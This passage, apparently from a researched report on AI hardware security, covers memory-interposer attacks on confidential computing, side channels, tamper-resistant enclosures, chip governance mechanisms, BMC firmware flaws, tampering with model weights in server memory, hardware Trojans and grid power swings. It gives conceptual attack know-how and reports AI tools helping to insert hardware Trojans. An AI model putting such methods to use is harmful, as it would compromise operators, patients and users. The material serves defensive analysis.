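TEE.fail also defeated GPU attestation without breaking a GPU. A customer who rents a protected GPU relies on signed reports from both the GPU and the host processor. With the stolen Intel key, the team could sign a report for a protected virtual machine that did not exist. They paired it with a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. NVIDIA's signature was valid, but nothing tied that GPU to the machine the customer thought it was using. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, accepted this evidence while running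 with no protection. A developer whose key service trusted the same evidence would have sent the attacker the key to its model weights.

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) showed that an attacker can tamper with DDR5 memory as well as read it. The team's device, an interposer, drops selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The old data decrypts normally because the processor has no way to check how recent it is. On Intel TDX, the team switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original settings, which left no sign of tampering in its attestation. Each attempt to switch the mode had a 50% chance of working. The team also gave its own virtual machine the startup record of a trusted one, so that it passed attestation whatever software it contained. According to The Hacker News'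 *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this was the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

TDX has an optional, stronger integrity mode, which Intel had recommended as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM. It would have stopped DDRop's theft of another customer's memory but not the forged attestation. Turning it on is worthwhile for a cloud customer, but it does not restore the guarantee that a remote machine is what it appears to be.

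### What the chip makers did about it

The companies mostly kept to their positions. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such attacks are out of scope, and Intel did not plan to give WireTap or Battering RAM an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* both ruled out fixes. Yet in December 2025 AMD released updates for another out-of-scope attack that needs physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. This may be because AMD could fix that flaw with new firmware, whereas Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the encryption circuit in existing processors.

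Whether the vendors' position is reasonable depends on which attackers the customer is worried about. Guards and locked racks keep strangers away from servers but offer much less protection against the company that employs the guards. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and governments that compel access as ways an interposer could be installed. Installation takes minutes and a single visit, and the attack then runs entirely in software.

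A customer can reduce the risk by accepting attestations only from a list of particular processors in places it trusts. Without a list, an attacker can use a key stolen from any Intel server in the world to pass off a false machine as genuine. With one, the attacker has to reach a listed server. Intel points out that owners can already use the certificates they hold to show which machines are theirs, and Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are introducing lists or location checks. This works well for a company that attests servers in its own building, but a cloud customer still has to trust the operator, at least to guard the building.

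These attacks all targeted the host's memory modules, which sit in slots. A GPU's high-bandwidth memory has no slot to put an interposer in, because it shares a package with the processor. The data inside it is readable to anyone who does get in, however. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the weights as unencrypted there on Blackwell as well as Hopper, which contradicts the earlier claim that Blackwell encrypts its memory, and gives the reason as a prohibitive slowdown. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, allow a rough check. They assume 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte. An H100 moves about 3,000 gigabytes a second to and from its memory and can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so the share of its computing power needed is

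3 × 10^12 × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 11%

That would be expensive but perhaps not prohibitive, especially with dedicated circuits. The estimate leaves out the extra delay on each access, which could matter more.

### What power, radio waves and timing give away

An attacker can also learn about a model without accessing its memory. Small variations in a chip's power use can reveal its secret keys, and they can also reveal something about the model it is running. So can the electromagnetic field around the chip. The time each step takes also gives information about the model, because a larger layer of a neural network usually takes longer.

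A model's structure is easier to recover than its weights. A network runs its layers in order, and each kind and size of layer produces a recognisable stretch of signal. To find a weight, an attacker guesses its value, predicts how the power should vary with different inputs, and compares the prediction with measurements. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by 1, 2 and 3, and uses more power when the result has more 1s in binary. If the weight is 3, the results are 3, 6 and 9, which each have two 1s, so the power stays level. If it is 5, the results are 5, 10 and 15, and the last has four 1s, so the power jumps. Real signals are noisy, so the attacker has to combine a great many measurements.

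Both kinds of attack have worked on the small chips used in cameras and robots. In *TPUXtract* (2025), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues recovered the layer structure of models on Google's Edge TPU with 99.91% accuracy by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. In *BarraCUDA* (2025), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered the weights of image-recognition networks from NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. The attackers in both experiments could hold a probe close to the chip, the same access that someone who buys a robot or a smart camera has.

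Full-size graphics cards also leak information about the neural networks they run. In *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?* (2022), Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor beside a card's power cable and worked out the networks' structure, but not their weights.

Recovering the weights of a large language model from a data-centre GPU would be much harder, and published demonstrations are difficult to find. The GPU does thousands of multiplications at once, often for several users, so the signals overlap. Recovering 8 billion weights would also take three months, even at a thousand a second. An intruder with that much time in a data centre would probably do better to attack the host's memory.

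Cryptographic keys are a more realistic target because they are short. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the weights of that model, and anyone who has the right key may be able to decrypt all the weights. Petrie and Aarne therefore want encryption circuits designed so that neither timing nor power use reveals the key.

### Sealing the machine

One defence against intruders who can reach the circuit board is a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows afterward that someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from the monitoring of nuclear material, and note that most data centres already have the cameras. Seals are useful only if somebody inspects them, and intruders can apparently defeat some Cold War designs.

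A tamper-responding enclosure erases the device's keys as soon as it detects an intrusion. Its walls contain a mesh of fine wire, and a circuit continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance. A drill that breaks or bends the wire changes the reading, which triggers the erasure before the intruder can get to the keys. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, odd voltages and sudden changes in temperature. A battery keeps these protections working when the power is off, since an intruder could otherwise unplug the machine first.

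Products like this exist for small cryptographic processors. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such equipment. IBM and Private Machines sell them. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though researchers broke an older IBM model.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) removes the need to store a key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same design, such as whether each memory cell tends to start up as 0 or 1. Each time the device needs its key, it measures these differences and calculates the key from them. If the measurements come from the mesh in the enclosure wall, cutting through the wall destroys the key. A PUF needs no battery, but generating the key can take seconds, and stopping some attacks requires a response within milliseconds. The key also exists briefly in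 ordinary circuits each time the device uses it, and a skilled intruder might read it there.

An AI server is much harder to seal than a small cryptographic processor, mainly because of heat. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. A barrier between the chip and its cold plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the enclosure also contains the cold plate, the coolant pipes have to pass through the enclosure wall. Air cooling needs openings, which designers might fill with metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a probe.

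Repairs are also a problem, because no one is supposed to open the rack. At about one failure a month, a rack of 72 GPUs would have some 60 failures in five years. A restart would clear many of them, but if one in ten needed a new part, the operator would have to make six repairs. Petrie and Aarne suggest building in spare accelerators. Spares suit NVIDIA's racks, where every GPU connects through central switches, better than Google's TPUs, which pass data to their neighbours, so a failed chip disrupts the routes. If each GPU were sealed separately, the operator would replace fewer good parts along with each bad one, but the enclosure would have to fit every new design.

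False alarms could also be costly, especially if the response destroys the chip. An operator with 100,000 sealed GPUs, each with one false alarm in a thousand years, would still lose 100 a year. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that buyers would accept an extra 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with strong support from leaders.

Some protection may move into the chip itself. Amir (*AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, 2026) reported in November that AMD is building a defence into the silicon to protect the back of the chip. This seems to be for its Versal line of reprogrammable chips, not its data-centre GPUs. Petrie and Aarne think governments could probably get through even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate.

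### When the owner is the adversary

The hardest case is a chip that has to enforce rules against its owner, who has years to work on the machine and can buy extra chips to practise on. Owners already attack their own chips for profit. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack* describes one who removed the factory limits on an NVIDIA card.

Supporters of such chips call the features hardware-enabled mechanisms. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe four main kinds:

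- **Verified workloads.** The chip helps prove facts about a model's training or use, such as how much computing it took.
- **Verified clusters.** Encrypted connections show which accelerators are working together, and could limit how many may do so.
- **Location checks.** The chip provides evidence of where it is, which would help enforce export controls.
- **Offline licensing.** The chip works only while it holds a valid licence.

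O'Gara and colleagues argue mainly that chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but an accelerator is a physical object that comes from one of a few companies. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end AI chips, so rules for them would hardly affect other users. O'Gara and colleagues also expect rivals to race less if each can check that the others are keeping to an agreement. Governments might relax some export controls if they could see where chips had gone and how they were being used.

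Petrie and Aarne propose the most detailed design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), in work commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. In this design, a small "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator, and a secure enclosure stops the owner from interfering with either. The processor's design would be public, so that each side could inspect it, and changing its rules would need the approval of parties named in advance.

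A limit on the size of a training run shows why this is complicated. In 2023, a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. One H100, at about 10^15 operations a second, would need 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years. No single chip can therefore break the limit, and the mechanism has to add up the work of thousands. In outline, it could work like this:

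1. The guarantee processor sits on the accelerator's connection to the network, possibly inside a modified network card, where it can see the data going in and out.
2. It encrypts outgoing data so that only approved accelerators can read it. This establishes which machines belong to the cluster.
3. The guarantee processors count operations and combine their totals.
4. They sign a certificate that the run stayed under the limit, without revealing the code, data or weights.
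5. If the agreement calls for enforcement, they stop the accelerators when the total reaches the limit.

Reporting past use needs less physical protection than preventing future use. A tamper-evident enclosure can be enough for reporting, because inspectors can check a random sample of chips. If an owner has altered 10% of its chips and inspectors examine 100, the chance that they miss every altered one is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If the owner has altered only 1%, the chance is 37%, and inspectors would have to examine about 500 chips to get it below 1%. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. To prevent future use, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the owner can bypass its restrictions, because evidence of tampering does not deter an owner who is willing to break an agreement openly.

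Software that uses existing confidential computing would be quicker to introduce than new hardware, but Petrie and Aarne warned in April 2025 that it was probably not safe against sophisticated owners with unrestricted access. Six months later, TEE.fail showed that an owner may need only $1,000 and a soldering iron to break its protections. The software could still help within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a large effort to cheat, but it is a weak basis for a treaty between rival governments.

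Even if the mechanisms worked, there would be good reasons to worry about them. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that governments could use them to watch citizens and suppress legitimate activity, and that companies fear for their trade secrets. Checking compliance on the chip and reporting only the result would address much of this, but it would not settle who approves new rules. An owner who accepts a limit on enormous training runs this year could face much more intrusive rules next year if the approving parties agree on them.

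A chip that can refuse to work is also a risk to availability. NVIDIA has publicly opposed kill switches, arguing that attackers could use them too. Petrie and Aarne accept that someone could use a compromised guarantee processor to sabotage the accelerator. A stolen licensing key or a failed licensing service could stop thousands of machines at once, including a hospital's, and spare machines would not help if they needed the same licence. Designers could limit the damage with long licences and exemptions for small systems, but a long licence also gives a cheating owner more time before it expires.

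Chips with the protection built in would also take years to displace older ones in leading AI development. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work, which would be between 2030 and 2034 if work started in December 2026. Adding a separate device to existing accelerators would be faster, but an owner could detach it more easily, so it would depend even more on an enclosure that can handle the heat and allow for repairs.

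## Can a buyer tell whether hardware has been altered?

Hardware-enabled mechanisms protect a chip against its owner, but buyers usually worry that somebody else has changed the hardware. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, names counterfeit chips, server firmware bypasses and GPU memory exploits as reasons AI security must extend beyond software.

When the hospital receives its eight-GPU server, the hospital's chance of detecting an alteration depends mostly on whether it has something genuine to compare the server with. The table lists the easiest case first.

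| What someone altered | Best test | What the test requires | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A part is counterfeit or has a false label | Inspection, X-rays, electrical tests | A genuine part for comparison | A used part sold as new |
| Someone swapped a part in transit | Signed record of components | A manufacturer that made the record | A part that reports a copied serial number |
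| Someone changed the firmware | Reading the storage chip directly and comparing hashes | Access to the board, the vendor's list of hashes | Malicious settings; flaws in the genuine firmware |
| The chip contains a hardware Trojan | Imaging the circuit | A chip to destroy, the designer's secret files | A Trojan that was already in the design |

### Counterfeit and relabelled parts

Laboratories start with cheap checks, such as examining the markings under a microscope and wiping them with solvent. A counterfeiter who has sanded off the old markings often prints new ones on a coating that dissolves. An X-ray shows the size of the silicon and the wiring inside the package, which should match a genuine part. Electrical tests show whether the part works at its rated speed and temperature. A lower-grade chip relabeled as a better one may pass a quick test at room temperature and fail only when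 it gets hot. Finally, the laboratory can open a few samples and read the maker's marks on the silicon.

In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office bought 16 electronic parts from online sellers, and none was genuine. Laboratory tests identified 12 as suspected counterfeits, and the other four had part numbers the office had invented. The office had asked for rare and outdated parts, so the result is weak evidence of how common counterfeits are. The tests do suggest that ordinary laboratory methods catch fakes of that quality.

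A GPU is harder to fake than a voltage controller because it has a key that NVIDIA certified. A cheaper model relabeled as a B200 cannot produce a valid B200 attestation, but a worn B200 sold as new can, because its key is genuine. The hospital can ask the manufacturer whether it has seen that serial number before, and can check how many damaged memory rows the GPU has replaced with spares. A high count would show that the card has been heavily used, but a count of zero would not prove that it is new.

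### Parts swapped on the way

Some hardware has been altered on its way to the buyer. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed implants and sent the equipment on to its buyers.

The signed records in NIST's SP 1800-34 prototype are a defence against this. In outline, they work as follows:

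1. At the factory, a program lists the machine's components, such as memory modules, drives and network cards, with their makers and serial numbers.
2. The manufacturer signs the list and ties it to a key in the machine's trusted platform module, which also holds the record of measured boot.
3. On delivery, the buyer's program checks the signature and confirms that this machine has the right key. Otherwise a thief could send a different machine with a genuine list.
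4. The program reads the components again and compares them with the list.
5. The buyer repeats the comparison while the machine is in use, and after a repair adds a signed record of the new part.

The comparison is quick and doesn't damage anything, so the hospital can check every server instead of a sample. It would reliably catch a careless swap, such as a cheaper drive in place of the original. A careful attacker can evade it by adding a device that doesn't identify itself to the system, and so won't appear in any list, or by giving the substitute part the original's serial number.

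Most parts in a server report their own identity, so a counterfeit part could misreport what it is. HD Moore, a security researcher who has studied server management since 2013, describes the problem in *Lights Out*, a 2026 conference presentation. The baseboard management controller (BMC) requests identifying information from each network card, power supply and GPU on the server's management bus. On the path that Moore examined, a part needs no credential beyond its connection to the bus. A counterfeit part could also attack the BMC, because some BMC software uses the lengths and counts that the part supplies without checking them. A GPU that signs its own attestation is much better protected against substitution than the power supply in the same server.

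### The computer that outranks the operating system

The firmware in a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) is probably more useful to an intruder than any other firmware in the server. The BMC is already running when the host's firmware starts. It can send keystrokes to the server's console and set what the server boots from. On some models, it can also read and write part of the server's memory without the operating system detecting it.

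Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the server's disk does not remove an intruder from the baseboard management controller (BMC), because the BMC's software is stored on a separate chip. Installing new BMC firmware should remove the intruder, but the BMC itself carries out the update and reports its version afterward, so a compromised BMC can fake both. iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in the BMCs of HPE servers in 2021, pretended to install the upgrade and remained in place. It could also wipe the server's disks on command.

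NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes work by its security team, first presented in 2023, on AMI's widely used BMC firmware. Without the source code, the team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. One flaw let an attacker run code on the BMC before logging in. From the BMC, the team got into the host's operating system without a password and changed the host's stored settings to turn off secure boot. Measured boot should have recorded the change, but a customer would notice only by checking the record. AMI patched the flaws. NVIDIA notes that its own DGX H100 relies on a BMC.

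Moore's 2026 work covered many more products. His team unpacked 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and had AI models search them for flaws. The project used 38 billion tokens in a month, about half of them for large-scale measurements. Most of the leads were wrong, but the team confirmed 123 findings, rated nine of them critical and 14 high, and drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors. Most of the flaws require a valid login, but four combinations of flaws, in three vendors' software, gave administrator access without one.

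The team also scanned the public internet and a sample of internal networks to see how many machines were exposed. BMCs made up nearly all the devices in the internal sample and about two-thirds of those on the internet.

| | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Easy to take over without a password, through flaws known before | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| The same, including the new flaws | 22.9% | 29.2% |
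| Sends strangers data that helps them guess a password | 18.6% | 47.4% |

The internet figures include about 28,000 decoys that security researchers run to attract attackers. Without them, about 29% would be easy to take over, the same share as on internal networks. The internal sample comes from customers of runZero, the security company that Moore co-founded, so it may not be typical. Even so, a hospital cannot assume that its management network is safe just because outsiders can't see it.

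*Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports that some of the exposed controllers manage servers with a million dollars' worth of GPUs and have a web login with no password. In August, Kerner described the new flaws as largely unpatched. In September, runZero published details of critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source project on which several manufacturers base their controllers (todb, 2026, *Lights Out*).

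### Checking firmware without asking it

A hospital that queries a compromised BMC for its firmware version may get whatever answer the intruder chose. A better test is to connect a reader to the storage chip on the circuit board, copy the firmware and compare its hash with the vendor's. This takes a technician some time for each server, and the server has to be off. Some servers have a separate root of trust that checks the BMC's firmware automatically whenever the BMC starts.

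Security companies sell a third option, firmware scanning. Eclypsium compares a machine's firmware with a database of 15 million known-good versions, according to its *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026). This can reveal altered firmware even if the buyer never received a list of hashes. The blueprint gives no detection rate, and independent measurements of such scanners are hard to find.

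Comparing firmware can miss an alteration, however good the tools are. Moore found that on about four generations of one controller, an attacker with access could hide a program in the saved settings. The program ran at every start and survived a reset, but the firmware stayed exactly as the vendor had shipped it, so its hash would still match.

Genuine firmware can also be insecure. One Huawei management card came with a built-in key that gave full administrator rights over the network and kept working after the owner reset the password. Nobody had altered the card, so comparing it with a genuine one would have shown no difference.

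Moore therefore mostly advises limiting who can reach the BMC. He recommends that owners switch off IPMI, the old management protocol in which he found many of the flaws, give every controller its own username and password, and keep the controllers on a separate network, ideally isolated from each other as well. These steps cost little and also help against flaws that nobody has found yet, which a hash comparison cannot do.

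### Changing a model's answers from below

In October 2026, Eclypsium researchers demonstrated that an intruder at this level could remotely change an AI model's weights while they were in the server's memory. CNN first reported this in Lyngaas (2026), *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. In one test, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of getting immediate medical help. The attack took less than a minute and users had no sign of it, according to a Taiwanese report, 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*.

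Eclypsium's report, *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, explains that the usual checks miss this because a "sufficiently privileged component" can change the weights "after the normal verification steps have completed" (quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026)). A hash of the hospital's model file would still match. The report also gives a less dramatic example that may worry software companies more. A small change could make a coding model more likely to choose an unsafe component or write "a specific insecure pattern" (quoted in Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026)).

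Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish account of CNN's story, explains that the attack works only if the attacker first gets into the BMC or the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. Certain protections must also be off. An intruder who controls the DPU can then read and change code and data in the server's memory.

NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. The reply is consistent with Eclypsium's own conditions. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes clear that NVIDIA took part in the demonstration, so the reply should not be read as a rejection of the research. The remaining dispute is over how many real servers have the protections on. The IOMMU can block a device from reaching the server's memory if the server is configured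 to do so, and Moore's scans suggest that getting into a BMC is often easy.

Eclypsium has an interest in the answer because it sells a platform for verifying AI hardware. Two independent hardware security experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible, and Eclypsium briefed the National Security Agency and CISA. The demonstration is good evidence that the attack works on a badly configured server, but not that anyone has used it or that it works on a server with the protections on.

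The hospital's practical defence is to confirm that the IOMMU is on, isolate the BMC and DPU, and regularly run its fixed set of old scans. Those scans may not reveal a change that affects only one kind of patient.

### Hardware Trojans

Researchers have built many hardware Trojans to study, but nobody appears to have publicly shown that a manufacturer or an intruder put one into a commercial chip.

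Two well-known accusations of hardware back doors are disputed. In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported an undocumented way into a programmable chip with military uses. The access was real, but the manufacturer said that it had not designed a back door and that the function was an internal test facility. In 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and no one has publicly produced one of the chips.

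The absence of publicly known trojans is only mildly reassuring, because trojans are very hard to find and an intelligence agency that found one might keep it secret. Still, an attacker has little reason to go to the trouble of planting one while a quarter of the BMCs on a network may be open to much simpler attacks.

Ordinary testing is nearly useless against a Trojan that waits for one particular 64-bit value. Testers can instead compare a suspect chip's power use with that of a known-good chip, since even an inactive Trojan uses a little power. The difficulty is how little. A B200 has 208 billion transistors and uses up to 1,200 watts. If a Trojan has 1,000 transistors and each uses an average share, it adds

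1,200 W × 1,000 / (208 × 10^9) ≈ 0.000006 W

The power draw of unaltered chips of the same model can easily differ by 1%, or 12 watts, which is two million times what the Trojan draws. Measuring a small area of the chip at a time makes the Trojan easier to detect, but the tester still needs a chip that is certainly clean for comparison, and none exists if the factory put the Trojan in every chip.

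Imaging avoids this problem by comparing the chip with its design. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues, reports the best measured results. One group introduced 40 small differences between the design files and four real chips. The other group photographed the chips with an electron microscope and used software to search for the differences, finding 37. The three it missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, which was made with a 28-nanometre process. Current AI chips are made with much finer processes. The search also produced about 500 false alarms among some 1.5 million circuit cells. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000, and someone would have to check each one.

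The hospital could not use this method, despite its high detection rate of 93%. The test destroys the chip, so it can only show that the sampled chips were clean, and it would almost certainly miss a single GPU altered for a single customer. It also requires the design files, which NVIDIA has strong reasons to keep secret. And if the Trojan was already in those files, perhaps inside a circuit block that the designer bought, the chip will match the design and the comparison will miss the Trojan.

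Creating a design-stage Trojan used to require an expert in chip design, but AI may be making it easier. NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Caution* (2026) summarises a study led by Jason Blocklove, which found that systems like ChatGPT could help insert flaws that leak data or give an attacker remote access. The summary calls these Trojans "undetectable", but an experiment can only show that particular tools missed them.

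### The charge against NVIDIA's H20

The most prominent recent accusation concerns the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door risks in the chip. The regulator cited American proposals to track exported chips and said that US experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could be located and shut down remotely. It published no technical evidence. NVIDIA denied that its chips have back doors, and a few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, added that they have no kill switches or spyware either.

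US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill as introduced gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require a way of verifying the location of controlled chips, and it required exporters to report diverted chips. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks. Both proposals concerned future requirements, so they do not show that the H20 already had such a feature.

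Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built software that could estimate which country a chip was in, and that customers could choose whether to install it. The software can help an honest data-centre owner keep track of its equipment, but it does little to stop smugglers, who won't install it.

A location check can work without satellite signals. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × t km away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km, so it could be in southern Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting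 the key and using it on a computer closer to the server. Researchers have stolen such a key from an Intel processor, though not from an NVIDIA GPU.

A check like this only requires the chip to sign a number, and doesn't require any means of switching the chip off. Much of the firmware is closed, so Chinese customers can't easily confirm that a chip signs the number and has no such off switch.

### What could settle such a charge

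If the H20 had a back door and an accuser had found it, the accuser could prove it fairly easily by publishing a method that lets independent laboratories take over or disable an unmodified H20 bought on the open market. Even then, people might disagree about whether the back door was intentional. A suspicious customer would see the Huawei card's permanent administrator key as a back door, but Moore lists it as one defect among many, and careless engineers do leave such keys behind.

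Proving that there is no back door is much harder. NVIDIA could let inspectors read the firmware's source code, build it themselves and confirm that the hash of their build matches the one in the GPU's attestation. This would be strong evidence about the firmware, though inspectors could still overlook a well-hidden flaw. Imaging a random sample of chips would give some evidence about the circuits, if NVIDIA handed over the design and the method worked on such small features. An easy first step would be for NVIDIA to explain the registers that Gu and colleagues found still visible in confidential mode on the related H100.

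Customers can also test for remote shutdown, the part of the charge that matters most to them. A shutdown command has to arrive from outside, so an owner can run the GPUs on an isolated network, record all the traffic and see whether anything unexplained goes in or out. Isolation would block an ordinary remote command whether or not the chip has a back door, but it would not stop a Trojan that responds to a particular value hidden in ordinary data. A company that runs a public chatbot cannot cut its machines off from what users type, which could contain such a value.

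The public evidence does not prove the accusation about the H20. NVIDIA's denial is plausible, but outsiders cannot verify it. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. NVIDIA stood to lose billions of dollars in sales if customers believed the accusation, and China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

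## Does trust in the hardware have to include its power supply and building?

A GPU with no back door still stops working when the power fails. Whether that makes the hardware less trustworthy depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. People who base trust on the chip usually draw it around the server, and NVIDIA's confidential computing treats power cuts as out of scope. Operators and grid engineers draw it much wider. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of data-centre power, describes stability as depending on how the computing load, the power converters, the site's wiring and the grid interact, rather than on any single device.

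A trust boundary that excludes the power supply and building is reasonable for secrecy, because a power cut does not reveal a model's weights. It is hard to defend for availability, and even for secrecy it depends on the building being guarded.

### Why AI training makes power swing

Most large electricity users run many machines that start and stop at different times, so the machines' swings in power draw roughly cancel. In a training job, thousands of GPUs calculate together and then wait together while they exchange gradients. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, 2025) reports that a GPU runs near its rated power while calculating and can fall close to idle while communicating. In the paper's recording of a large job on H100s, most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second).

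Meta's engineers describe a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 GPUs in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*. If every GPU on a site that size drew 600 watts less at once, demand would fall by 50 megawatts, a third of the site's supply, and return a moment later. Demand also drops when one failed GPU sends a whole job back to its last checkpoint, and it stays low until training resumes.

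Inference draws power much more steadily than training, because users send their requests at different times. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) confirms that inference does not create power fluctuations like those from training.

### From the server to the generator

Power reaches a GPU through several converters. A typical site has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries provide power during an outage until diesel generators start, and each server has its own power supply. These converters keep the GPU's power constant when the incoming voltage changes, so if the voltage falls, they draw more current. The extra current lowers the voltage on the supply line further, which can make a small disturbance grow.

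Power stations cannot adjust their output fast enough to follow the swings in demand. According to NVIDIA, they take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise. The greater worry is resonance, in which small pushes at the right rhythm build up a large movement. Choukse and colleagues give three frequency ranges where this can happen. Below about 1 Hz, whole regions joined by long power lines can swing against each other, and between 1 and 2.5 Hz, neighbouring generators can. From about 7 Hz upward, the shaft between a turbine and its generator can twist back and forth until the metal fatigues.

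The main power swings that Choukse and colleagues recorded are too slow to match the resonances of turbine shafts, judging by the frequency ranges they give, although they describe the swings as close to those resonances. The recording overlaps with the two lower ranges. Sharp jumps in power also contain weaker, faster components, so the shafts are not entirely safe.

In simulations from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), demand fluctuating at about 1 Hz caused oscillations that spread across different areas of the grid. With the largest simulated share of data centres, the grid's frequency varied by about 0.5 Hz from peak to trough, which would be an emergency on a real grid.

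Protective equipment adds a different risk. When a UPS detects a voltage dip, it protects the servers by disconnecting its site from the grid and switching to backup power. If many sites do this at once, the grid suddenly has too much generation and its frequency rises. *From Grid to Chip* gives the example of Ireland, where losing 387 megawatts of data-centre demand pushed the frequency from about 50 Hz to 50.341 Hz.

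### Smoothing the swings

Storage can fill the gaps. Suppose a GPU alternates between high and low power for equal times, with a difference of ΔP watts and f cycles a second. To keep the grid's supply level, a store has to absorb half the difference for half a cycle, so it needs

E = (ΔP/2) × 1/(2f) = ΔP/(4f)

*A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's GB300 racks store about 65 joules per GPU and cut average peak demand by about 30%. Slower power swings require more storage to smooth. For a 600-watt swing, 65 joules is enough at 2.3 Hz or faster, but at 0.2 Hz the GPU would need 750 joules. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) recommends supercapacitors for changes lasting less than a second, because they tolerate constant charging and discharging, but only batteries can carry a load for minutes.

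Operators can also keep power draw from falling by giving idle GPUs pointless work. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs continuously on Meta's GPUs and can draw up to 800 watts on each. The program times its own instructions and gives way when they slow down, because a slowdown means the real job needs the circuits. On a training cluster the size of a region, it removed the pulses completely and slowed training by less than 3%. This is the best evidence that smoothing works at scale, although the electricity it uses is wasted.

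GB200-generation GPUs have built-in controls that set a minimum power level and limit how fast power may rise or fall. They can also keep power up for a while after a job stops. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a minimum of 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Brief peaks can still reach 110%, so a 100-megawatt job could swing by 20 megawatts, too much for a utility that allows only 10. Choukse and colleagues prefer to combine GPU controls with energy storage in the racks.

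The built-in feature also wears out. Choukse and colleagues expected its life to be reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, but Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts it at one to two years, depending on use. Oracle's estimate was part of its explanation for writing its own software, but Oracle had also had more time to learn how long the feature lasts.

### The oscillation in Dominion's grid

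The best-documented oscillation from a data centre has no known connection to AI. It occurred on the network of Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia, apparently in June 2022. Soon after four hydroelectric units shut down one night, the voltage around a group of data centres began to oscillate 14.7 times a second. Staff at three substations noticed flickering. The oscillation lasted about two hours and stopped shortly after a change to the setting of a voltage-control device.

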